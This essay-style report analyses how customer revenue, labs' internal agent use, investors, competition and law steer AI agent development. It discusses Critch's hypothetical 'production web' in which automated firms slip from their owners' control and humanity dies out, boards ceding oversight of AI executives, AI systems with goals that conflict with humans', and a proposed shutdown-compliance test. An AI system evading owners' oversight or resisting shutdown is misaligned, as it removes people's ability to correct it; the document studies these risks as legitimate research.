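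### What Anthropic's revenue shows

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before a planned share sale, makes it possible to test parts of this theory. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that the company's revenue rose to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) attributes much of the growth to businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work.

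There is good evidence that one AI capability, coding, brought in sales. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) credits the company's early focus on training its models for coding with attracting a steady stream of business customers. Anthropic's revenue in 2023 was only $41 million, so it must have been counting on later sales at the time. This fits the theory that buyers' money steers AI development if the theory includes expected sales, but it also fits the simpler explanation that researchers picked a problem that interested them and found customers afterwards.

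Coding may also have been easier to improve, because a computer can check whether a program passes a test. In Acemoglu's model, higher research productivity can produce the same concentration of effort as a larger market. We can't separate the two explanations using revenue figures alone. We would need to find a skill that is easy to train but hard to sell, or the reverse, and see how much effort developers put into it.

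Other figures also suggest that coding is a valuable market. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that non-coding users of Claude Enterprise, the version for large organisations, average under $75 a month. At that rate, a customer would need more than 110 such users to spend $100,000 a year, and more than 11,900 customers spend at least that much. But many of them are large companies that could easily have thousands of office users, so the figures don't prove that coding accounts for most of the spending.

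DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, Claude Code harcamalarının getirisini ölçecek* cites data from Jellyfish, a company that sells analytics to software teams, showing that spending on coding agents had risen tenfold since the start of the year, to about 2% of engineering costs. Another tenfold increase would bring it to roughly a sixth of the total if other costs stayed the same. Jellyfish's chief scientist says spending is rising so fast that finance departments already find it difficult to plan, and that companies increasingly want to optimise what they spend.

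Anthropic's pricing may also influence what it builds. Most of its revenue comes from customers who pay by the token, a small unit of text, code or images that a model processes. If answering a question takes 2,000 tokens and a long programming job takes 2 million, the job brings in as much as a thousand questions at the same price per token. This rewards a developer for building agents that can work for hours on their own. It could also tempt the developer to build agents that waste tokens, but competition limits this. Rijo reports that Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5. Revenue from a given kind of task then rises only if customers order more than two thirds more of it.

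When buyers pay by the token, agents have some influence over spending. A coding agent, for example, partly determines the bill when it decides how many approaches to try. But people still control the budget. DonanımHaber describes new Anthropic tools that let managers set shared budgets for groups and compare spending with results.

A few buyers also have a lot of influence. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, which brings the nine-month total to about $33 billion and the five customers' share to about $8 billion. Anthropic has not named them, so we can't tell whether they use Claude themselves or build it into products for others. Either way, a developer has good reason to listen to customers who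 spent an average of more than $1.6 billion each.

AI-run enterprises do not yet appear to be a large market. The agent payments that Hodge could identify are tiny next to the billions of dollars that Anthropic takes in each month. The hypothetical example also assumed that agents' spending grows faster than people's. But Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in a year, apparently mostly from human-run organisations, so an agent market that only tripled in that time would have fallen further behind.

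### Laboratories as users of their own agents

AI laboratories may be the closest thing so far to a large automated customer, because they use their own agents to develop the next ones. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's research and development, up from almost nothing at the start of 2026, and that more than 30,000 agents do research and engineering there at any one time. Business Standard reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to Anthropic's code in September.

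In April 2026, the value of this internal use passed Anthropic's monthly spending on staff. It grew more than 250-fold between January and September. Anthropic valued the use at the prices customers pay, which presumably exceed its own computing costs, and it left stock-based pay out of staff spending. Both choices make the agents' use look larger relative to staff spending.

This internal use isn't trade, but it still costs the laboratory revenue. If a laboratory could sell a batch of compute for $100 but uses it for its own research, it gives up $100 now because it expects the results to be worth more later. In effect, it outbids its customers. It needs agents that can run experiments, produce training data and evaluate models, all of which Claude does at Anthropic. Few outside customers need machine-learning experiments, so a laboratory's own demand could lead it to develop a skill that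 would otherwise have a small market.

Anthropic describes the process as a feedback loop in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves itself, as the company's core business plan, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. The filing is partly an advertisement to investors, so its claims about the loop's results may be exaggerated. Code per engineer has risen more than 45-fold since 2024, but that doesn't mean research is going 45 times faster.

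This weakens the connection between outside customers and what Anthropic improves. If a laboratory divided its effort according to use, and its own use grew from 5% to 40% of the total, the share of effort influenced by outside customers would fall from 95% to 60%, even if they still paid for all of it. This is not a closed loop in the economic sense used earlier, because Anthropic still buys chips, electricity and data-centre space from others, partly with money from outside customers.

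Outside customers and the laboratory's own researchers both currently want models that are better at programming, so it is hard to tell which group is steering development. Their interests could diverge. A model that is excellent at designing experiments but writes reports people find unreadable might suit a laboratory whose other agents read the reports, but it would frustrate other users.

### Why people's organisations may be slow customers

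In *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, a response to Hadfield and Koh, Bryan (2025) argues that AI agents will affect the economy much less than they could. A worker can try a chatbot on their own, but the most valuable uses of agents require changes to how an organisation works and to things outside it, such as laws and customers' expectations. He expects the benefits to lag behind technical capability, perhaps by many years.

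Bryan lists the requirements for an agent to do a job. We have to explain the task to it and make sure it tries to do it. These are mostly technical problems, and he assumes for the sake of argument that they are solved. The agent must then be able to succeed while dealing with other agents and people who have their own aims, and get information and help from them. Finally, suppliers, customers and regulators have to let it act. Bryan considers these later requirements the hardest because better algorithms alone can't meet them.

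He gives the example of a car manufacturer whose agent looks for a supplier of a part. To keep an easier job, a worker may hide how much time a new part would save. Managers whose careers depend on the choice will try to influence the agent. If the agent then negotiates a 20,000-page contract that covers every contingency, somebody has to sign it, and it isn't clear that a person should be liable for a document nobody can fully read.

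History partly supports this view. A farmer in 1885 could have foreseen that electric light would replace gas lamps and that cars would make it easier to get to market, but the larger benefits came from tractors and electric pumps, and took decades. Tractors needed suitable ploughs, adjustable wheels, local dealers and mechanics, and they were most useful on bigger farms with grain silos and perhaps a railway connection. Similarly, factories gained little from electricity when it replaced their old source of power, and much more once they reorganised around it.

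Bryan's argument suggests a way that slow adoption could push developers toward automated customers, though he doesn't say it will. A new AI-run enterprise has no managers who fear for their careers and no old procedures to change. Suppose a new negotiating agent is worth $1 million a year to any company that uses it. There are 1,000 human-run companies, of which 5% adopt it each year, and 50 AI-run enterprises, all of which adopt it at once. In the first year, each group is worth $50 million to the developer, even though there are 20 times as many human-run companies. A developer that needs revenue soon might design the next version for the AI-run enterprises.

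By the fifth year, a quarter of the human-run companies use the agent and pay $250 million. The AI-run enterprises would have to grow fivefold to match that spending. Slow adoption therefore gives AI-run enterprises an early advantage, but they keep it only if they multiply quickly or human-run companies never adopt the agent.

AI-run enterprises also face many of Bryan's obstacles. They need suppliers who will deal with them and regulators who will let them operate, and they have to cope with other agents' schemes. Andon Market avoids office politics among managers, but people still have to sign the lease and employ the staff. The advantage would be greatest for enterprises that trade only with other AI-run enterprises, but few, if any, exist.

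The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) reports that the same group of customers was spending about nine times as much on Claude as a year earlier, even after allowing for those who cut back or left. This fast adoption doesn't necessarily contradict Bryan, because spending isn't the same as benefit, and much of it may go to uses that, like the farmer's electric light, fit into existing work. A coding agent, for example, can submit its work through a software company's existing review process. Bryan notes that programmers were already using such agents in production in 2025, while his hardest cases involve purchasing, bargaining and management. If he is right about those, human customers' money may pull research toward skills that fit existing organisations, and leave the other skills to automated customers.

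### Investors and laboratories' own aims

Current sales have less influence on which capabilities a company builds if someone other than its customers pays for research. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure was 201% of its revenue, so its customers could not have been paying for all of it. That share fell to 55% a year later, but the company had about $132 billion in cash and investments at the end of June 2026, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. That is about eight times its revenue for the first half of 2026, so it could afford to pursue an unprofitable line of research for a long time.

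However, investors usually want their money back, and most of it has to come from future customers. Muppidi and Hirsch cite a tally by The New York Times that puts Anthropic's contracts for computing and other infrastructure at up to $807 billion. The company's cash would cover only about a sixth of that. A developer with such commitments has to care a great deal about what buyers will want in five years. Investors' money therefore shifts influence from today's customers to the ones investors expect. If investors believed that AI-run enterprises would become the largest buyers, developers could start building for those enterprises when they barely existed.

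Some investors have another reason to spend because they also sell computing to the companies they fund. Amazon and Google, for example, own large stakes in Anthropic and benefit when it uses more of their computing, whether or not customers like the results. This could favour capabilities that need a lot of computing, such as fleets of agents that work around the clock.

A laboratory's leaders may also have aims that don't depend on profit. According to Daily Sabah, Anthropic must by law balance its investors' interests against the benefit of humanity. After the company sells shares, a majority of its seven founders will direct 50.1% of the votes on important matters. The Indian Express reports that the company delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, even though it was racing to meet demand. Ghaffary reports that it used 6% to 12% of its computing resources for safety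 monitoring, depending on the type of research.

These choices depart from what current sales alone would suggest, but they don't show that Anthropic ignores buyers when it chooses what to improve. A delay changes when a model arrives, and safety monitoring may also attract companies that worry about what an agent could do to their systems. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety, so investors may underestimate how much its own aims affect its decisions.

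### When one model serves everyone

Buyers have less power to steer AI if training for one customer improves the model for all of them. Suppose a laboratory has ten units of effort to put into programming or negotiation, and each unit adds 10 points to the skill it targets and 8 to the other. Putting all ten into programming adds 100 points to programming and 80 to negotiation, and the figures are reversed if all ten go into negotiation. Even a complete change of customers would then make only a modest difference. If each unit added only 2 points to the other skill, the gains would be 100 and 20, and it would matter far more who was paying.

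Nobody knows how much of the improvement in one skill carries over to others, and the amount probably differs between skills. Anthropic trained its models heavily for coding and now sells them for research, analysis and office work too, which suggests that some of the improvement carries over. But the company may also have trained for those tasks directly. Bryan mentions the "jagged frontier", the tendency of AI to be good at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others that seem no harder. AI's abilities would be less uneven if every skill improved together.

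The spillover also has to reach the qualities buyers disagree about. Better reasoning probably helps a model both teach a child and negotiate with a supplier's agent. But buyers can still disagree about whether the model should take ten seconds to give a thoughtful answer or half a second to give an adequate one. A developer can offer both versions if each has enough customers to pay for it.

Buyers can also specialise a general model themselves. Hadfield and Koh note that companies can adapt a commercial model with their own data and that anyone can download and modify an open-weight model. An AI-run enterprise could take a model built mainly for human programmers and pay for a few weeks of extra training in negotiation. Agents might get the capabilities they pay for long before they spend enough to influence a developer's plans.

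## Whether competition favours enterprises that serve people less

Buyers can steer AI development toward what people want only if the businesses they pay still have a reason to serve people. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher and former algorithmic stock trader, argued in a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, that competition could remove that reason. He tells three versions of a story in which automated companies form a "production web" and humanity eventually dies out, although nobody planned it. The stories are hypothetical and contain no data, so their plausibility depends on the argument behind them.

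### The production web as an argument

In the first version, software companies sell assistants that study a firm's cash flow and staff and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the assistants can do almost all of their work. Automated companies in construction, materials, property and utilities then begin to trade among themselves, and with robots they can soon make nearly anything without outside suppliers. The argument has five premises:

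1. Companies that automate their management negotiate and produce faster than companies that people run.
2. Fast companies prefer fast partners, so automated companies trade more and more with each other.
3. Companies that keep people in charge lose business until they automate too.
4. Regulators can't keep up, or they relax the rules to attract the companies.
5. The companies' software pursues production rather than people's interests, so resources move to production that doesn't serve people.

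If all five hold, the web eventually uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

The Magentic assistants' preference for the first offer is some evidence for the second premise, but developers may fix that flaw.

The third premise depends on whether human approval is worth its cost. Suppose waiting for a manager's approval costs a company $50 per deal but prevents mistakes that would cost it $80 on average. The company should keep the manager. If better software cuts the average cost of those mistakes to $20, a rival without a manager saves $30 per deal. The premise becomes more plausible as AI improves. The company also ignores mistakes whose cost falls on others, so it may remove the manager sooner than is best for everyone else.

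Critch describes two ways regulators could fail. In the first story, the companies switch to digital currencies, so auditors have no records to follow. In the third, governments demand detailed reports, but the companies move to countries with looser rules. Those countries grow richer, and stricter ones relax their rules or fall behind. Competition law doesn't help because it focuses on consumer welfare, and these companies sell people plenty of cheap goods.

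### Why it may not matter who goes first

In the second story, companies automate engineering before management rather than after. In the third, banks automate instead of being bypassed. Both end the same way as the first. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and someone who wanders off will hurry to catch up, but the group still gets there.

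He calls such a process "robust" and "agent-agnostic", meaning that it tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. Competitive pressure keeps it on course, because if one company slows down, its rivals take its customers' orders.

Suppose 20 companies could each remove human approval from their purchasing, and each has a 90% chance of refusing on principle. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse is only 12%, and a single company that removes approval is enough to put pressure on the others. Convincing one company to hold back would barely change this, but a rule binding all 20 would. Critch therefore recommends reducing competitive pressure as well as making individual AI systems safer.

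The claim holds only if each step pays off for whoever takes it. If the first company to remove its managers loses money on bad deals, the others have no reason to follow. Competition can also have the opposite effect, and Critch acknowledges that industries have sometimes raced to improve their safety standards.

### A company that is loyal to its owners

In the comments under the post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed the fifth premise. He asked why a company would maximise production if its AI did what the shareholders wanted. A company loyal to its shareholders can automate just as fully, trade with the same partners and produce just as efficiently. He could not see when it would start using its resources against their interests.

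Competition puts pressure on how companies earn money, but much less on whether they ask their owners how to spend it. For example, two freight companies might use identical software and each earn $10 million a year. One company's AI asks the owners every January what to do with the profit, while the other's buys more lorries without asking. Both companies close deals equally fast, and the first loses no orders by asking its owners.

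Critch replied that boards would give up control gradually. At first, the automated chief executive checks its plans with the board. The board then decides that these meetings slow the company down and tells the AI to act without them, even though the AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement.

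Christiano thinks an AI that keeps its owners satisfied while drifting away from what they want is badly designed, and that more work on making AI loyal would solve the problem. The two disagree partly about how much supervision an AI needs. If owners have to approve each deal, supervision is slow and puts them at a competitive disadvantage. If they can trust the AI to make deals alone and hand over the money on request, as the freight example assumes, supervision puts them at almost no disadvantage.

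Another commenter, Carl Shulman, doubted that governments would stand by. The US and its closest allies then had combined economies worth more than $40 trillion, and China's was worth more than $14 trillion. He argued that these powers are few enough to negotiate, and that loyal AI advisers would warn their leaders of the danger. Shulman thought reasonably loyal AI would remove most of the risk. Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that, this century, competing societies gradually give up control of their technology and humanity dies out as a result. This is a personal judgment that no model supports.

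Even a company loyal to its owners may harm people who don't own it. Suppose a company can earn an extra $10 million by draining a town's water supply, which costs residents $20 million. If the residents own 10% of the shares, they gain $1 million and lose $20 million, while the other owners gain $9 million. If the residents own the whole company, they lose $10 million overall and will tell it to stop. Another commenter similarly argued that a rising share price doesn't necessarily benefit shareholders, because they also drink the water and buy the products.

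Owners can also lose out without noticing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes a "Hollow Economy" in which agents use up real resources to meet targets that companies can measure, while missing what people intended. Checking the work properly is expensive, so each company gains by skipping the checks. This explains the waste better than Critch's stories do, because it requires only that work be cheaper to produce than to check, not disloyal AI or a goal of maximising production.

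### When one company reinvests everything

Critch also replied that entities with no plan except to acquire more resources tend to outcompete those with other aims, such as people who want good relationships with their children. Suppose two companies each start with $100 million and earn 20% a year. One pays a quarter of its profit to its owners and grows by 15% a year, while the other reinvests everything and grows by 20%. After 30 years, the first is worth $6.6 billion and the second $23.7 billion, about 3.6 times as much.

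The gap depends heavily on how much the first company pays out.

| Share of profit paid to owners | Company's size after 30 years | How many times larger the rival that pays nothing is | Payment to owners the following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $22.6 billion | 1.05 | $45 million |
| 5% | $18.5 billion | 1.3 | $185 million |
| 25% | $6.6 billion | 3.6 | $331 million |
| 50% | $1.7 billion | 13.6 | $174 million |

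The larger company is larger only because its owners waited for their money while the smaller company's owners spent theirs. Neither group has lost out, provided the larger company's owners can still collect. If it started paying out a quarter of its profit, they would receive almost $1.2 billion in the first year. The smaller company's owners received about $2.2 billion over the 30 years, and if they had invested each payment in the larger company, they would now be exactly as rich as its owners.

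But if the owners of the larger company can't collect, the company would control most of the two companies' resources and use none of them for people, even though its shares might still trade at a high price for a while. Reinvestment makes this failure worse but doesn't cause it. Critch's reply therefore depends on a separate reason why owners would become unable to collect, such as the board that gradually gives up its meetings.

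Christiano argued that selection by reinvestment is also very slow. He estimated that if people on average save 99% of their income and one person saves 95%, that person's share of the world's wealth falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to saving, the loss is closer to a third, which makes his point slightly stronger. Bigger spenders lose much more. By the same formula, someone who saved 75% while everyone else saved everything would lose 90% of their share, though their wealth would still grow a thousandfold.

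A fall in people's share of wealth does little harm if they want things that the economy can keep producing. It matters more for land and other things in fixed supply, as in Korinek's model. A person whose wealth has grown 1,000-fold could still be outbid for a house by a company whose wealth has grown 10,000-fold.

The calculation also assumes that both companies earn the same return. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) says it is an open question whether larger pools of capital earn higher returns, but expects that they will with AI, because once everyone can analyse the same public information, the main obstacle to profiting from it is a lack of capital. If the company that reinvests everything earned 22% instead of 20%, it would be 5.9 times as large as the other after 30 years. This would favour large companies, including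 any that people own.

Critch suggested that organisations that care only about growth have another advantage, because people who want influence may find it easiest to get by copying or funding them. These organisations share an aim, so they may also cooperate with each other better than the societies around them do. Christiano asked for an example. If American and Chinese manufacturers each wanted to grow, he said, an American company that freely shared its methods with Chinese rivals would do worse than one that charged for them. Critch answered that two automated monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained. This is plausible, but companies loyal to their owners could make the same agreement.

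### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., January 2025) argues more broadly that people could lose influence because machines become more competitive in almost every role, even if no AI system seeks power. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises the economic part of the argument, in which AI replaces workers and takes over economic decisions, so people become irrelevant to the economy. At present, a company has to offer conditions that workers will accept and products that shoppers will buy. People who earn no wages can't threaten to quit, and they have less to spend.

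*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls this economic argument "unconvincing as stated" because some people will still earn a large income from capital even if wages disappear. Christiano made the same objection to Critch, but this critic expects only a small fraction of people to have such an income. If that is right, production would continue to serve human owners while most people lost their economic influence. Power would then be concentrated in a small group of people, which is a different problem from machines escaping human control, though the difference may matter little to people who own no capital.

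Owners may also hold the wrong assets. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) points to the industrial revolution, when factory owners started with far less than landowners and soon overtook them. If a landowner has £1 million growing at 3% a year and an industrialist has £100,000 growing at 10%, the industrialist catches up in 35 years. The landowner could keep pace by buying shares in factories, but only if the factories sell shares and the landowner recognises which ones matter. An investment fund that buys every listed company removes the need to pick the right ones, but it can't buy shares in companies that don't sell them.

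The outcome is even less favourable if AI systems own the new capital themselves. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a scenario in which people and AI systems accumulate separate stocks of machines and buildings. The AI systems respect human property, yet the human share of the economy gradually vanishes. Suppose human output starts at 100 and grows by 3% a year, while AI output starts at 10 and grows by 20%. After 30 years, human output has more than doubled to 243, but almost all of the growth has gone to the AI systems, and the human share of the total has fallen from 91% to 9%.

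People could still use politics to claim part of that growth. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes letting AI-run corporations accumulate resources, answers the disempowerment objection by noting that people keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But in a scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), robots become legal persons, then the main producers and consumers, and finally most of the electorate, so people can still vote but no longer win. The scenario is a story rather than a forecast, but it shows how much people's political power depends on keeping AI systems from gaining political rights.

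Jedlička objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes matters worse. Workers who lose their jobs may organise, and voters who expect to lose theirs may act sooner. The criticism is fair, since people have often resisted new technology, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. It also applies less to Critch, because people in his third story do demand a shutdown. By then, governments can't achieve one without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them, so the timing of resistance may matter more than whether it happens.

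### Wages when compute can do every job

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo, an economist at Yale who also advises Anthropic, works out what might happen to wages. He assumes that AI can eventually do all economically valuable work if it has enough compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. He calls work a "bottleneck" if the economy can't grow indefinitely without more of it, as may be true of energy or food production. Other work, such as crafts or live performance, is "supplementary". In his model, AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

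People still earn wages because compute is never free. In the earlier trading example, an AI could make 10 designs or 2 repairs in an hour, and a person could make 1 of either. An hour of a person's repairs saves half an hour of AI time, while an hour of designing saves only six minutes. If AI time costs $40 an hour, the person does best to make repairs and earns $20 an hour. The AI will also do repairs once the economy needs more of them than people can supply. Comparative advantage therefore gives people a wage but doesn't reserve a whole industry for them, and supplementary work pays less than it would cost to automate.

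If all work is a bottleneck, output in the long run is

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is the amount of compute, *H* is the compute needed to replace all human workers, and *A* is what a unit of compute produces. Workers' share of income is *H*/(*Q* + *H*). Suppose there are 100 workers, each of whom does the work of one unit of compute, and a unit produces $50,000 a year.

| Units of compute | Total output | Wage per worker | Workers' share of income |
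|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10 million | $50,000 | 50% |
| 900 | $50 million | $50,000 | 10% |
| 9,900 | $500 million | $50,000 | 1% |

Workers' share approaches zero, but their wages don't fall. Nearly all the growth goes to whoever owns the compute.

Restrepo also shows that total wages would be at least as high as in an economy without AI. Suppose a representative group of workers moved to an area where nobody used AI. They could produce as much there as people did before AI. In a competitive market, moving them can't raise total output, so they must already have been producing at least that much where they were, and their wages reflect it. This result applies only to total wages, so people with a particular skill may still suffer a sudden pay cut when AI learns the last task that only they could do.

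The reasoning fails if production also needs something scarce. If the workers' area needs farmland, the workers have to outbid the AI economy for it. Restrepo replies that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, and that people own those resources. This may be little help to a tenant farmer, who doesn't own the land.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, consider the benefit to workers "much less assured". Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated. Wages have also tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. A scarcity of rare minerals could limit growth. And if shareholders in AI companies become rich enough to dominate politics, they may change the rules so that workers no longer receive what their work is worth.

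The shift could take decades. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. If replacing a person takes as much computation as a brain performs, replacing all 8 billion people would take at least 80,000 times the computing power of the world's computers. If compute doubled every year, people's share of income would take 19 to 26 years to fall to 10%. But the brain estimates are very rough, and AI may need much less computation to do the same job.

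The model supports the ownership side on one point, that a collapse in workers' share of income need not make people poorer, provided they own the compute or receive some of what it earns. But it can't show whether competition favours production that serves nobody because, as Thompson and colleagues point out, Restrepo's formula for output combines what the economy produces with how much people value it. More output is therefore better for someone by definition, which excludes the waste that Critch fears.

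### Evidence that would separate the two sides

Both sides expect automated companies to grow fast and trade with each other, so neither observation would settle the argument. High reinvestment wouldn't either, because patient owners may want it.

| What to measure | If Critch is right | If Christiano is right |
|---|---|---|
| Whether automated companies pay when owners ask for money | Owners find it harder to collect as competition increases | Owners can collect, and give up only the growth that the money would have financed |
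| How companies do if they automate deals but let people decide what to do with profits | They lose trade to companies without that control | They keep up, apart from the effect of what they pay out |
| How often boards review their AI's aims | Reviews become rarer, even where boards regret it | Reviews continue, because they cost little |
| Human consumption as automated output grows | It stops rising, then falls | It rises for owners, perhaps much more slowly than output |

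The last measurement needs the most care, because most people's consumption could also fall if a few owners kept the gains. In the *Taxonomy* scenario, for instance, stock market indices gradually diverge from human prosperity. This could happen because machines serve other machines or because few people own shares. To tell which, researchers would have to look at what the owners themselves receive.

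Real AI-run enterprises are too few and too dependent on people to provide this evidence yet. Until they can, researchers could experiment with a market like Diagon in which some enterprises have to ask simulated owners how to use their profits and others may keep everything. They could first give both groups the same skills and speed, then make each consultation slower and see at what delay the enterprises that consult owners start to lose contracts. They could also tell every enterprise to shut down and return its money to its owners, and count how many comply.

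## How law, taxes and public spending could steer an agent economy

Developers build what they expect to sell, so governments can steer AI development by influencing what sells. Governments decide who pays when an agent's deal goes wrong, which agents may enter a market, and how much of its income an AI-run enterprise keeps after tax. They have tried few of these measures on AI agents so far, so the arguments for and against each one rest mostly on reasoning rather than on evidence.

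### Registering agents to people and companies

A court can act only against someone it can identify. Hadfield and Koh point out that legal identity is an invention. The Qin dynasty imposed surnames partly to tax people, and firms today must register with a state before they can sue in its courts. The simplest rule for agents would let an agent make contracts only if its owner had registered it to an identified person or company that is responsible for everything it does.

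Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) call the technical part "identity binding" in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. A system first checks who the person or company is, then links that identity to a particular running copy of the agent or to its actions. A phone call from an agent could then carry its controller's identity, which would make scams easier to trace. Binding doesn't settle who should pay for a mistake, but it gives a court an identified person or company to start with.

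Registration can expose people's business to everyone they trade with. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a national identity layer in China that tries to avoid this by hiding who is behind an agent from its trading partners. Only a lawful authority acting under due process can find out. A small firm could ask a rival's supplier for a quote without revealing its plans, but it would have to trust the authority to follow the rules.

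Coverage is a bigger problem. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, find that no organization can issue identities to every agent on the open internet. A commercial platform can register its own agents, but anyone can run an unregistered agent at home. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could link more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people.

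*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a stricter system that checks whether a registered agent's action is legal before the agent takes it, and blocks the action if it isn't. The system also would not relay messages from a copy of an agent unless the copy was registered separately. This could prevent many unauthorised purchases, but only by registered agents.

### Who pays for a surprise

Suppose a florist tells an agent to get ready for the wedding season. The agent misjudges demand and orders a huge batch of custom vases. The supplier spends $50,000 making them, and nobody else wants them. The florist had used the agent for years without trouble and couldn't have foreseen the order.

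| Rule | Who bears the $50,000 loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agency law, and the order looked normal | The florist, because the agent seemed to have authority |
| Ordinary agency law, and the supplier should have doubted the order | The supplier |
| The registered owner answers for everything | The florist, or the supplier if the florist can't pay |
| The developer answers for defects | The developer, if someone can prove a defect |
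| The agent is a legal person with $10,000 | The agent pays $10,000 and the supplier loses $40,000 |
| The agent is a legal person with $50,000 of insurance | The insurer |

The rule affects which agents developers can sell. If the chance of such an order is 1 in 1,000 each year, the expected loss is $50. Suppose a developer offers a feature that halves the risk for $20 a year. A florist who bears the full loss would buy it, because it cuts the florist's expected loss by $25. If the florist can lose only the $10,000 in the agent's account, the feature saves the florist just $5 and doesn't sell, even though it prevents more loss than it costs. Compulsory insurance could restore demand for safer agents if insurers can tell which agents have the feature and charge less to cover them.

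Making owners pay for everything would therefore favour predictable agents with firm spending limits. The main objection is that it would be unfair. Hadfield and Koh note that few legal systems make people pay for harm they couldn't foresee or avoid, and that even strict product liability has exceptions. An agent's acts also normally bind its principal only if they fall within the agent's actual or apparent authority, which is hard to define when the instruction is to make $1 million. Unlike the florist, the developer can redesign the agent, so it may make sense for them to share the loss.

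### Agents as legal persons

Hadfield and Koh also consider treating agents like corporations, which can sue and be sued in their own names. An agent would need assets that it controls and that a court can seize. This would be most useful where there is no owner to pursue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a hypothetical system that earns enough to pay its own server costs, keeps running indefinitely and then harms someone. It compares the system to a ship, which a court can arrest under maritime law when the owner is far away. The comparison is useful but imperfect because an agent, unlike a ship, can be copied, so a court might seize the money in one agent's wallet while a copy kept operating with another wallet.

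Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue for economic rights on different grounds. They expect AI systems with human-level abilities to pursue goals that people don't share, which would put the two sides in conflict. The abstract describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best to disable the other even though fighting harms both. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, so that both sides can gain from many small trades.

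Suppose, for illustration, that peace is worth 3 to each side, mutual attack is worth 1 to each, and a surprise attack is worth 4 to the attacker and 0 to the victim. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If trade adds 2 to each side for as long as peace lasts, peace is worth 5, more than the 4 from a surprise attack. But a side that expects an attack should still attack, so trade makes peace possible without guaranteeing it. The argument also depends on AI systems continuing to need something that people sell.

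In a summary for LawAI, Salib and Goldstein respond to the objection that their proposal is radical by noting that corporations and nation-states already have such rights. Corporations, however, have human shareholders, while an agent that owned property could keep the surplus from its trades and spend it on whatever goals it was built to pursue. Developers might then gain customers that don't act on behalf of any human. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) raises the question of whether such agents could together hold enough assets to influence markets or politics, or to withhold resources from people. This worry is consistent with Korinek's model, in which people keep the surplus if machines have no property rights.

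Personhood may also weaken accountability. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) reports the objection that it could create "unaccountable" legal persons, because machines are hard to punish. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) concludes that most legal systems could make AI a legal person but should refrain for now. Utah and Idaho have passed laws against AI personhood. For ordinary agents with known owners, registration serves the same purpose with less risk. The case for personhood is stronger for agents without owners, though a rule against releasing such agents might be better still.

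### The rules in force

*AI Identity* (2026) finds that no country has a liability framework for autonomous agents, and that the EU's AI Act classifies systems by risk but doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its mandate. More general laws fill part of this gap.

Under the US E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract isn't invalid merely because electronic agents made it, as long as their actions are legally attributable to the person the contract binds. If a florist's AI agent ordered vases, the florist couldn't cancel the order just because no human placed it. A court would still have to decide whether the agent's action was attributable to the florist.

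Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has stopped anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm, so the law doesn't resolve the florist's case either.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. But it compensates only individuals, for harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data, so a supplier left with unsold stock would get nothing. The directive may encourage developers to make agents physically safer without doing much about bad deals between businesses.

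### What the Australian report found

Reid and colleagues divide agent systems by how much governance the agents share. In some systems, one organisation controls every agent. In others, several organisations agree on common rules, as in a marketplace. On the open internet, agents may meet strangers with whom they share no rules. An organisation can fix most problems alone only when it controls every agent.

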